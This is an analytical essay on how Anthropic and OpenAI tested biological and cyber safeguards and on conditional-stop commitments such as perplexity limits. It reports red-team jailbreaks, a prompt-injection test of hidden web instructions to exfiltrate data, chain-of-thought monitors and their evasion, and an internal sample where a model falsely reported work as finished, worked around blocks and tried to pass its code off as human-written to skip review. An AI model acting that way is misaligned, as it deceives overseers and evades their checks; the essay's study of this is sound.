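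Anthropic expected strong public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which could mean up to 73 days a year. It published no calculation deriving this estimate from its measurements. The estimate is reassuring if a weapons project needs advice over weeks or months, as Anthropic assumed. But an attacker could save questions for the days when a jailbreak works, and Anthropic admitted it was unsure how much a novice could gain in a short time. It considered the other routes, such as buying a secret jailbreak or abusing a trusted customer's account, unlikely.

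Anthropic concluded that it had met the standard. Its published report supports the finding that universal jailbreaks had become much harder to find. It is harder to judge from the report whether Anthropic had blocked the right routes, because the company did not publish its detailed threat models or its account of the safeguards on other companies' platforms. Threat modeling and safeguards on those platforms are two of the seven criteria in its standard.

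There was less evidence on protection against theft. Anthropic described its controls at length, including a requirement that a second person approve any employee's access to the model weights, and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. It reported that 5.2% of its staff worked on security, just inside its target range, and that outside auditors had suggested important improvements. It did not publish how far its hired attackers got when they tried to break in.

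### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

ChatGPT agent browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks for its user. OpenAI described its tests and safeguards in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025); developers publish system cards alongside new models. The company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the safeguards for its High level anyway, because its earlier models had been close to the threshold and several small improvements can add up to a large one. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, this was the company's first High rating in biology.

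The capability tests gave mixed results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten questions that require a thorough search of the scientific literature and that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. It did worse than o3 on two other sets of questions, but it had apparently changed during the testing and begun to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. SecureBio also thought the agent's skill at combining sources would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

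OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all requests for help with weapons, and never to give detailed, practical help with biology that has both harmful and harmless uses. It also added a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier checked whether text was about biology, and if so, a slower reasoning model determined whether the user could see it. OpenAI banned users who tried to get help with a biological threat.

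OpenAI published test results for each layer separately, but no comparable rate for the whole system. The agent gave safe responses to 88% of the difficult prompts written by expert red-teamers. The classifier caught 96% of biology-related text, and the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous text in a deliberately hard test set. The reasoning model receives only text that the classifier flags, so if these rates applied to the same requests and the misses were unrelated, the two stages together would catch about 80%. Including the agent's own refusals, between 2% and 3% of attacks would get through everything. That estimate is unreliable because OpenAI tested each layer on different examples and the misses may well be related.

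OpenAI did publish the results of attacks on the whole system. Sixteen red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, of which they considered 110 unsafe. Sixteen of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It did not publish the limits or say how many of the 16 submissions it had decided to allow. Without that number, readers can't tell how often the safeguards failed and how often the red-teamers and OpenAI disagreed about what was dangerous.

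FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, tested the agent for 40 hours and found three weaknesses that let it bypass some of the safeguard layers but not all. It judged the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the monitoring could be a single point of failure. If it found no complete bypass in that time, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 13 hours of testing, at 95% confidence.

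The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found seven fully successful universal attacks that OpenAI could reproduce in early versions of ChatGPT agent. It found them over four rounds of attack and repair, which began with o3 and an earlier set of safeguards. AISI had an advantage over ordinary attackers because it could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy text. OpenAI fixed all seven and planned to give AISI the updated system for further testing. It later described this work as a continuing collaboration that was not tied to any one launch and also covered GPT-5's safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also had early access to ChatGPT agent, but the system card includes no findings from its tests of the biological safeguards.

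These results are hard to interpret. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the red-teamers found, so it was unclear how hard new ones would be to find. Another round of attacks on the repaired system would have helped. If AISI had needed ten times as long to find an eighth attack, readers would have had some reason to think that the repairs did more than block the first seven.

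OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helped novices when its safeguards were in place. Contractors with scientific training outside biology took 60-minute quizzes about producing biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On the quiz about abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On the quiz about anthrax, the average was 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it.

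OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect and concluded that there was none. Its statistics support this but don't rule out smaller effects. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, the agent's effect on the abrin score could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 15.

One remaining risk OpenAI listed was that a user might piece together dangerous information from many questions that seem harmless individually. OpenAI considered this risk low because the novices in this trial had gained little. But the attacker in OpenAI's own threat model questions the model for weeks or months, so a one-hour quiz is poor evidence about this risk.

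OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The company accepted that people might still find a universal jailbreak after release, but expected this to be difficult and expected to fix any that became public. Elsewhere in the card, it made the stronger claim that users "cannot cause severe harm" through the routes in its threat model. The published results support only the more cautious statement. Readers cannot fully retrace the group's decision because it used a longer internal report, which OpenAI kept private partly to avoid helping attackers.

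The AI Lab Watch critique, *ChatGPT Agent*, found a similar gap in security. OpenAI described its protections for the weights in general terms but did not say whether they met its own standard for High models. The critique added that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim that they did.

OpenAI was more forthcoming about some tests in which the agent did worse than an earlier OpenAI browsing agent. In one test, web pages contained hidden instructions to fetch a user's private data and send it to an attacker. The agent resisted 67% of these attacks, compared with 75% for the earlier agent. It also refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, compared with 98% for the earlier agent. The product had other protections against hidden instructions, such as requiring the user to confirm certain actions, so the 67% figure does not measure how well the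 whole system resisted these attacks.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, June 2026

By 2026, Anthropic had revised its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 puts both models above CB-1 and below CB-2.

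Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5 has the kind of classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4 and continued to use on its recent frontier models, as well as new ones for advanced biology, cybersecurity and other subjects. When the new classifiers detect a restricted request in Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

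The biology tests in the card mostly measure what the model can do without safeguards. The most worrying result came from a crop-protection exercise in which six biologists with doctorates, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs did better than all three specialist pairs. Outside graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

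Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called it the strongest single piece of evidence that the model had reached CB-2. With six pairs, the result could easily be luck, since non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five if the two groups were equally good. All six pairs had access to the model, so the exercise did not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Anthropic published this result even though it counted against its own conclusion.

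For some automated tests, Anthropic set thresholds in advance. One task was to design RNA sequences and predict how well they would work. To reach the lower threshold, the model had to do better on average than three quarters of 57 human participants, many of them from the leading edge of the field. The model passed, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than the best human's. In another task, the model had to predict whether altered viral shells would assemble correctly. It beat the standard specialised program that served as the threshold, as several earlier Claude models had. Anthropic regards success on such tasks as necessary but not sufficient for CB-2.

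Other evidence suggested that the model's abilities were limited. Reviewers found it weak at original ideas and too willing to carry out plans after identifying flaws in them. In another trial, five teams used it to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. The company gave less weight to impressive test scores because AI systems often do worse in real work than in tests. That observation is reasonable in general, but a developer could use it to discount almost any alarming result.

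Anthropic described its decision as much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the unrestricted model could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". The definition of CB-2 does not say how many kinds of specialist a model has to replace, so a reader could accept every published result and still conclude that the model had crossed CB-2. Anthropic thought the model might already be able to replace specialists in a few areas.

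Anthropic used the new biology classifiers even though it had placed the model below the threshold, so safety depended less on that rating and more on how well the classifiers worked. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called them "robust enough for a general release" and admitted that they sometimes blocked harmless requests. In the system card, it said that they significantly reduced the risk from new weapons, but it put off a comprehensive review of them until a later Risk Report, so the public learned of the decision before seeing the full argument for it.

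The card describes the remaining risk. For known weapons, Anthropic rated the chance of catastrophe "low but still not negligible". For new weapons, it rated the chance low but higher than for any previous model, with significant uncertainty. It also acknowledged that a sophisticated and determined state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think such attackers were making this a priority, but readers have almost no way to check that judgement.

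For cybersecurity, AISI, bounty hunters and Anthropic's own staff attacked Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

### Risk Reports and the argument from inability

Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has argued that its safeguards are sufficient in two places: a Risk Report that covers all of its current models and their safeguards together, and a system card that explains what each new model changes. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic said that its conclusions about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were very similar to those in its February 2026 Risk Report, and referred readers to that report for its reasons. This avoids repetition, but readers checking the claim have to confirm that an argument about older models still applies to more capable ones.

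In the February report, Anthropic also discussed the risk that its models would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable protections. It therefore added new classifiers to Fable 5 that detect attempts to use the model to develop frontier language models. Anthropic changed how these classifiers worked within two days of the launch and recorded the change in the card.

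On AI research, Anthropic still relied on the argument from inability, saying that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. It supported this with failures from a sample of 886 everyday uses inside the company. In 16 of them, the model reported work as finished or checked when it was not. In nine, it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one of those nine, it tried to label its own code as a human's so that only one person would have to approve it, but a permission check stopped it.

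These failures are evidence that the model is a poor substitute for a researcher. They also count against its alignment, because the model tried to avoid a second review, which is itself a reason to require one. Anthropic used Claude to search the sample for problems, so the counts depend on how well Claude recognises its own mistakes.

Anthropic also relied on internal measures of how much AI was speeding up its research. It said these measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, but it did not publish them. METR also tested the model and reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's. This gives readers some independent support for the conclusion, but they still cannot check the unpublished measures.

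Anthropic kept the same approach for the successor release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a public version with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and a separate version with a different level of protection.

### Pass marks, remaining risk and outside findings

| Release | Marks set in advance | How the developer described the remaining risk | Published outside findings |
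|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | None for the safeguards as a whole | Strong public jailbreaks available one day in five to ten, or less | Combined results of outside attackers |
| ChatGPT agent | At least 95% for the biology classifier, and a benchmark effect for the novice trial | "Sufficiently minimized" | Results from SecureBio, FAR.AI and AISI |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Marks for some of the model's biological abilities | Low for new weapons, but higher than for any earlier model | Biology results from a Deloitte panel, AI research tests by METR, and cybersecurity tests by AISI |

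OpenAI came closest to setting a minimum score for a safeguard, but only for the part of its monitor that recognised whether a conversation was about biology. Telling dangerous biology from the rest is much harder. The reasoning model that did this caught 84% of dangerous text in its test, and OpenAI published no minimum score for it.

Anthropic's estimate for Opus 4 is the only description of remaining risk in the table that later events could clearly contradict. If strong jailbreaks had circulated for half of the following year, the estimate would have been wrong. Showing that a risk was not "low" is much harder. Anthropic's summary of the June 2026 card originally called the risk from misaligned behaviour "low", and about two weeks later the company corrected this to "very low" to match the main text. Readers cannot tell from the two phrases alone how big the correction was.

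Of the two 2025 reports, OpenAI's gives more of the conclusions that outside organisations reached about its safeguards, including FAR.AI's warning about a single point of failure. Anthropic published better figures on how long attacks took, but they came from individuals in tests that Anthropic had designed, and it drew the conclusions itself. OpenAI summarised the outside findings itself, so readers still had to trust it to choose the ones that mattered.

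## Why promise to stop before the test of future safeguards exists?

Anthropic and OpenAI could test the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Claude Fable 5 because those models already existed. They can't yet test safeguards for a model several steps beyond today's, because nobody knows what it will be able to do, how it will fail or which safeguards will contain it. Testers also can't plan attacks on safeguards that haven't been invented.

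Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that researchers call the chain of thought. One safeguard is a chain-of-thought monitor, usually another model, which reads this text for signs that the first model is planning something it shouldn't. The monitor works only as long as the important reasoning appears in the text. If a future model can plan an escape without writing anything down, its developer will need another way to detect the plan. Until someone invents that method, it is hard to say how many hidden plans it should catch, or how testers would know what those plans were.

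A developer in this position could stop training more capable models today, carry on and deal with the problem when it arrives, or write down its best guess at a test and commit to that. A conditional stop is a compromise between these options. The developer carries on for now but agrees to a later halt and a later test, without yet knowing what the test will be.

### The parts of a conditional stop

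A conditional stop has five parts. The trigger is the measurement or event that starts it. The default is the work the developer must then stop. The resume condition is what someone must show before that work may continue, and the judge decides whether they have shown it. Exceptions let some work continue during the stop, or release the developer from the promise.

Suppose a company tests its models every three months on simulated break-ins to well-defended networks. If a model succeeds in 30% of them, the company stops training anything more capable. It may resume once outside red-teamers have spent 2,000 hours trying and failing to get the model out of its containment. Three people who don't work for the company decide whether the red team tried hard enough. The company may keep working on the containment during the pause.

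A small change to any part can make this promise much weaker. If the company halts releases instead of training, it can still build a model that can attack the company's systems. If it exempts "safety research", it can describe most experiments on a new model that way. And if the company's managers replace the three outsiders, the people who lose money during the halt also decide when it ends.

When no sufficiency test exists, the company has to leave the resume condition blank or fill it with a goal such as "until we can monitor the model reliably". It can still write the other four parts. The trigger depends on what the model can do, and developers already have tests for that, though they have to guess how far below the dangerous level to set it. Naming a judge requires no scientific discovery, so a company that leaves that part blank has chosen to.

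### The first promises, in 2023

In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that a developer should specify which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve. METR asked for five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The first four roughly cover the trigger, how to detect it, the halt and the resume condition. Accountability comes closest to a judge. METR wanted outsiders to be able to check that a company was following its policy and to criticise it, but did not ask for an outsider with the power to keep the company halted.

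For some dangers, METR could specify what a company needed before resuming. If a model could help make biological weapons, the company needed reliable restrictions on its use and enough security to prevent theft of the model. It should not deploy the model, even internally, without the restrictions, or develop further models with such abilities without the security.

METR had no comparable list for a model that could cause human extinction, or for one that could quickly lead to such a model by automating AI research. It thought adequate protection might need "major advances in the basic science of AI safety", which could take a long and unpredictable time. It suggested that a policy might commit the company to pause indefinitely in that case. The template was therefore less specific about the worst dangers than about those people already knew how to handle.

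Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in the same month, sorted models into safety levels. Anthropic placed its own models at level 2, described level 3 in some detail and offered only early ideas about level 4. It promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, and so on up the scale, because it did not expect anything it wrote earlier to last. It acknowledged that it might have to pause training temporarily if its models improved faster than its safety work.

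Anthropic's more precise commitment was to define its level 4 evaluations before it first trained a level 3 model. These were capability evaluations, so Anthropic could have fully kept this promise and still had no test of whether its level 4 safeguards were sufficient. The promise did set a deadline, which Anthropic tied to the abilities of its models instead of the calendar. This is sensible if nobody knows how fast the models will improve.

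### The case for leaving the test open

METR offered conditional stops partly because people with opposite views of AI risk could accept them. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR with the framing, and other supporters faced an argument between people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry. Suppose one person thinks there is a 90% chance that the next few models will be dangerous, and another thinks the chance is 5%. They will never agree on whether to stop today. But both can agree to stop if certain tests show danger, because the second person expects the tests to require a stop only one time in 20. If the tests are accurate, development stops when the models are dangerous and otherwise continues.

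The pessimist and the optimist agree on less when the promise doesn't specify what would allow the developer to resume. The pessimist may imagine a proof that the model is safe, while the optimist may imagine a few weeks of red-teaming. They have agreed on the wording but postponed the argument until the trigger is met, when the optimist may have billions of dollars at stake.

Some pessimists also rejected the compromise because a conditional stop implies that training is acceptable until the trigger, and they did not trust anyone's estimate of the risk up to that point. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so a pause could be justified even if it usually turned out to be unnecessary. METR edited its page a month after publication because readers worried that the page would seem to recommend conditional pauses over an immediate, global and reliable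 one. METR also said that it did not intend these policies to replace regulation.

Another reason to leave the test open is that a test written too early is likely to be bad. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 to resume training whenever a model passed its capability evaluations with the safeguards switched on, it would have committed itself to a method that it dropped as flawed in 2025. Demanding numbers before researchers know what to measure may also lead them to measure whatever is easiest, and companies may then treat a good score as proof of safety.

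But a company that writes the test late already knows what its safeguards can do. If its new monitor catches 70% of planted escape attempts, the company will be tempted to decide that 70% is enough. Medical researchers face a similar temptation, which is why they register the main outcome of a trial before they see the results. A developer could do something similar by publishing a provisional test now and explaining why its present safeguards would fail it. It could change the test as it learned more, but it would have to do so in public, so readers could see whether the new version was easier.

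The default matters most when the evidence is mixed. Once a conditional stop is triggered, a company must wait while doubt remains, whereas it could continue if the rule were to stop only when someone showed that its model was dangerous. Anthropic applied the more cautious default to capabilities when it gave Opus 4 the stronger protections without having established that the model needed them. A conditional stop extends that default to safeguards, so the company has to show that they work.

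How much this is worth depends on whom the company has to convince. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement to investors would have legal consequences. But it objects that only Anthropic knows the original date and decides when the work is good enough. The objection is that a company does not really bear the burden of proof if it also decides whether it has met that burden.

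Even a strict judge may have too little evidence. Critics of the 2023 policies wanted evidence about problems that nobody had thought to test for, but expected companies to leave it out because nobody knew how to produce it. Some supporters hoped for tests of how well a developer understands its model, which would show whether the developer would notice problems that its other tests had missed. They admitted that no such tests existed yet.

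Finally, a conditional stop gives a company a financial reason to work on safety. METR stressed that the policy commits a developer to succeed at its protective measures if it wants to keep increasing its models' capabilities beyond a dangerous point. If a halt would cost a company $1 billion a month, the company would have reason to spend hundreds of millions in advance on better monitors and tests, even if it cared nothing about the risk.

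The same sum gives the company a reason to prefer an easy test. If a demanding test takes nine months to develop and a weak one takes two, the weak one saves the company $7 billion. The incentive leads to good tests only if someone can reject bad ones. Otherwise, the promise still usefully forces the company to produce a document and defend it, but it rewards the company for producing whatever document ends the halt soonest.

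### How much warning a trigger gives

A company could avoid halting if it set the trigger early enough to finish the safeguards before they were needed. How early that is depends on how fast models improve. One way to track this is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model can complete about half the time.

Suppose a company thinks a model will be dangerous once it can do tasks that take a person 40 hours. It sets the trigger at ten hours, which is two doublings earlier. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the company has eight months between the trigger and the danger. But it evaluates its models only every three months, and a model could pass ten hours the day after an evaluation, which would leave as little as five months. If the safeguards and the test for them take nine months to develop, the company may have to stop for as long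 as four months.

If the trigger is d doublings before the danger, each doubling takes t months, the evaluations are g months apart and the safeguards take b months, the company should plan for a stop of up to b − (dt − g) months. If the result is zero or less, the company does not have to stop.

The results depend heavily on the doubling time. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an update to METR's figures, reports that the older estimate was seven months and that more recent models imply about three and a half. The results below change only the doubling time.

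| Doubling time | Time from trigger to danger | Time left if the company notices three months late | Longest stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 7 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 11 months | None, with 2 months to spare |

A policy that seemed to involve no stop when it was written could therefore require one of several months a year or two later, even if its text hasn't changed. At a four-month doubling time, the company could avoid a stop by setting the trigger three doublings before the danger, at five hours instead of ten. It could also run its evaluations every month, which would shorten the stop to two months at most. Or it could avoid the stop entirely by starting work on the safeguards four months before the trigger, which is the kind of preparation that the prospect of a stop should encourage.

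The example favors the company because it assumes everyone knows where the danger begins. If the danger actually begins at 20 hours, the company may have only one month left when it notices the trigger, and the stop could last eight months. If it begins at ten hours, the company could keep training a dangerous model for up to three months before finding out.

The estimate of nine months is also doubtful. A company can estimate how long it will take to train a better classifier, because it has done so before, but not how long it will take to invent a way to read a model's unwritten plans. If the work took 18 months, the stop in the example could last 13. A company that makes a conditional promise about an unsolved problem is agreeing to a stop of unknown length, which is much harder to keep to than a stop of four months.

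### A limit on log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a conditional stop for the whole industry (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asked developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

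Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and only later train it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. To measure perplexity, they give the pretrained model some text that it has not seen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave a probability of pᵢ to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln pᵢ. The average over N tokens is

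L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

This average is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call pretraining loss or cross-entropy loss. Lower is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score zero. The perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

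GPT-3.5, the basis for the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on a dataset from OpenAI's codebase, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. Lower scores are better. Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year. Pachocki expects more such capabilities at 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be.

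These differences look small. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model that solved the math problems. The next window is at about 50%.

Pachocki uses this measure mainly because it does not require anyone to predict which ability will be dangerous. An ordinary capability threshold covers only the dangers on a developer's list. If new abilities mostly come from better pretraining, a limit on log-perplexity would also hold back the ones nobody had thought to test for. He worries that AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would not keep up.

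However, the measure is little help in deciding where to set the limit. Pachocki emphasises that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. The same is true of the next abilities, so there is no obvious reason to set the limit at 0.7 rather than 0.74.

The score also cannot fall below some unknown floor, because some text is impossible to predict. If the floor is 0.6, the improvement from 0.99 to 0.91 removed about a fifth of the avoidable loss, while an equal improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Pachocki himself expects small gains near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Limits at regular intervals of the score would therefore allow larger and larger leaps.

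The condition for resuming is hardly more definite than it was in 2023. A developer could build a new monitor and call it a successor to the old one. To check that claim, testers might train models to hide known plans and count how many the monitor finds. But a model trained to hide a plan may hide it differently from one that started hiding plans on its own. Agreeing on how to test the successor may be as hard as building it.

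IBTimes Australia cites a Reuters report that Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. For the stop he proposes, he gives a unit for the trigger but no number, and an example of a condition for resuming. He does not name anyone to judge whether these conditions have been met.

### How fast the limit would arrive

The lead time for such a limit depends on how quickly log-perplexity falls, and OpenAI's figures suggest that the fall has sped up sharply. In METR's analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

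Suppose the first limit were 0.7 and a developer's best model were at 0.76. At the slower rate, the developer would reach the limit in about two years and nine months. At the faster rate, it would take between four and five months, about half the nine months that the safeguards took in the earlier example. The developer would at least notice in time that it was nearing the limit, since it can measure loss throughout a training run instead of waiting for the next round of evaluations.

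It is uncertain whether the faster rate will last. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the change fits what was already public about OpenAI. On this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved its problems in early 2026, it applied two years of research at once and used computing power that it had not been able to use well before. Progress could therefore slow again once the company had caught up. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research, though he says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

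The bend in the line may also be partly due to how OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible because the test set was small. He adds that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

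### Comparing one company's loss with another's

Tokenizers matter even more for a limit that several companies share. Two companies' models that predict a passage equally well might each have a total loss of 200 on it. If the first company's tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens and the second's divides it into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Under a shared promise to stop once loss per token falls below 0.9, the first company would have to stop and the second could continue, although their models are equally good.

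A company could exploit this by switching to longer tokens, which would make its model look worse without weakening it. Measuring loss per character would remove this trick, since both models score 0.2. Differences in the text would still affect the score, because code is more predictable than conversation and a model does better on the kind of text it saw most in training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that, for such reasons, the curves published by Anthropic and OpenAI can be compared in shape but not in height.

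In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party could make a common set of test data fairly easily. They are more worried that companies would deliberately game the limit. Their example is a very capable model that always gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its loss becomes infinite as soon as the letter appears in the test, so it would stay on the permitted side of any limit. Auditors would notice this at once, but less obvious versions probably exist. Companies might also have innocent reasons to change their tokenizer or train for something other than predicting the next token. Auditors would therefore need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out abilities that the company had hidden.

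Even so, the three consider log-perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, because it is at least a number. This seems right for deciding when to stop, but it does not help with deciding when to resume, because a developer would still have to argue that its new monitor was good enough.

### Progress that the limit would miss

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December and published a loss curve for Anthropic's own models. He shares Pachocki's wish to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. His most important objection is that reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining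 loss.

IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the reply, gives the figures he used. The right-hand column shows scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

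A limit of 0.9 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was 12 points more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's curve, which hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress over those three years came from what it did after pretraining.

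This is strong evidence against using log-perplexity alone, but Pachocki did not propose that. He wrote of "perplexity and other measurements" and listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his measure. He and Larsen disagree more about what limits progress in the long run. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates abilities and later training mostly brings them out. If so, a company that could not improve its pretraining would eventually run out of abilities to bring out. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, a limit on pretraining would come too late to prevent what Pachocki and Kaplan both fear.

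The limit could also change how companies spend their money. IT之家 reports Kaplan's warning that developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He said Anthropic's larger pretrained models had done better on its automated tests of misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. But he acknowledged that the larger models are also better at recognising tests, which undermines the scores as a reason not to hold pretraining back.

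Kaplan would use several measures together, including benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The evasion tests are closest to what a conditional stop needs, because they test the model against the safeguard instead of measuring its general ability. A model may perform differently on any of the three when it recognises a test. Log-perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a piece of text, leaves much less room for this, so it remains useful as a check on the other measures.

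He also partly defended present monitoring. He agreed that more capable pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when asked to. But he expects that monitors will still catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping from a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation, if developers make the monitors more capable along with the models they watch. If he is right, the next condition for resuming could be a better version of an existing test, and developers could write much of it now.

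Limits on computing power are a possible alternative to both approaches, but they have become less informative as training has become more efficient. According to Kaplan's figures, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a promise to stop at that threshold would not have applied to them.

### Holding progress back, and for how long

An agreed limit would not stop researchers from finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues warn that unused discoveries would accumulate during a halt. If the companies lifted the limit, or one of them broke it, progress could jump almost to where it would have been without the halt. Thieves could also pass the discoveries to companies outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well.

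They still think the limit would do more good than harm. A delay gives safety researchers more time, which is wasted only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevented. Companies could also lift the limit gradually. Their condition, however, is that a reasonable third party should decide whether companies are complying.

On 30 November, eight days after Pachocki's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI should be allowed to surpass people. Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), an Argentine opinion column, reports that these limits would rise as safety improved, with safeguards required before each new threshold. According to the column, the statement set no number, deadline or arbiter, and gave the government no role. Altman and Brockman endorsed the principle in Pachocki's essay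 but did not supply the details he had left open.

On the same day, Amodei proposed a different kind of measure, a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one, according to Infobae. In the meantime, Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days, with an exception for work on alignment, security and safety, TechTrenches reports. Kaplan's list of measures also includes such a delay.

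A fixed wait avoids most of the difficulty with blanks, because everyone can tell when it is over. Companies could adopt one now without agreeing on what makes a monitor good enough. But the wait ends on schedule whether or not the safeguards are ready. In the lead-time example with a four-month doubling time, a 90-day wait could end about a month before the company had finished the safeguards.

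## Have developers stopped when their safeguards fell short?

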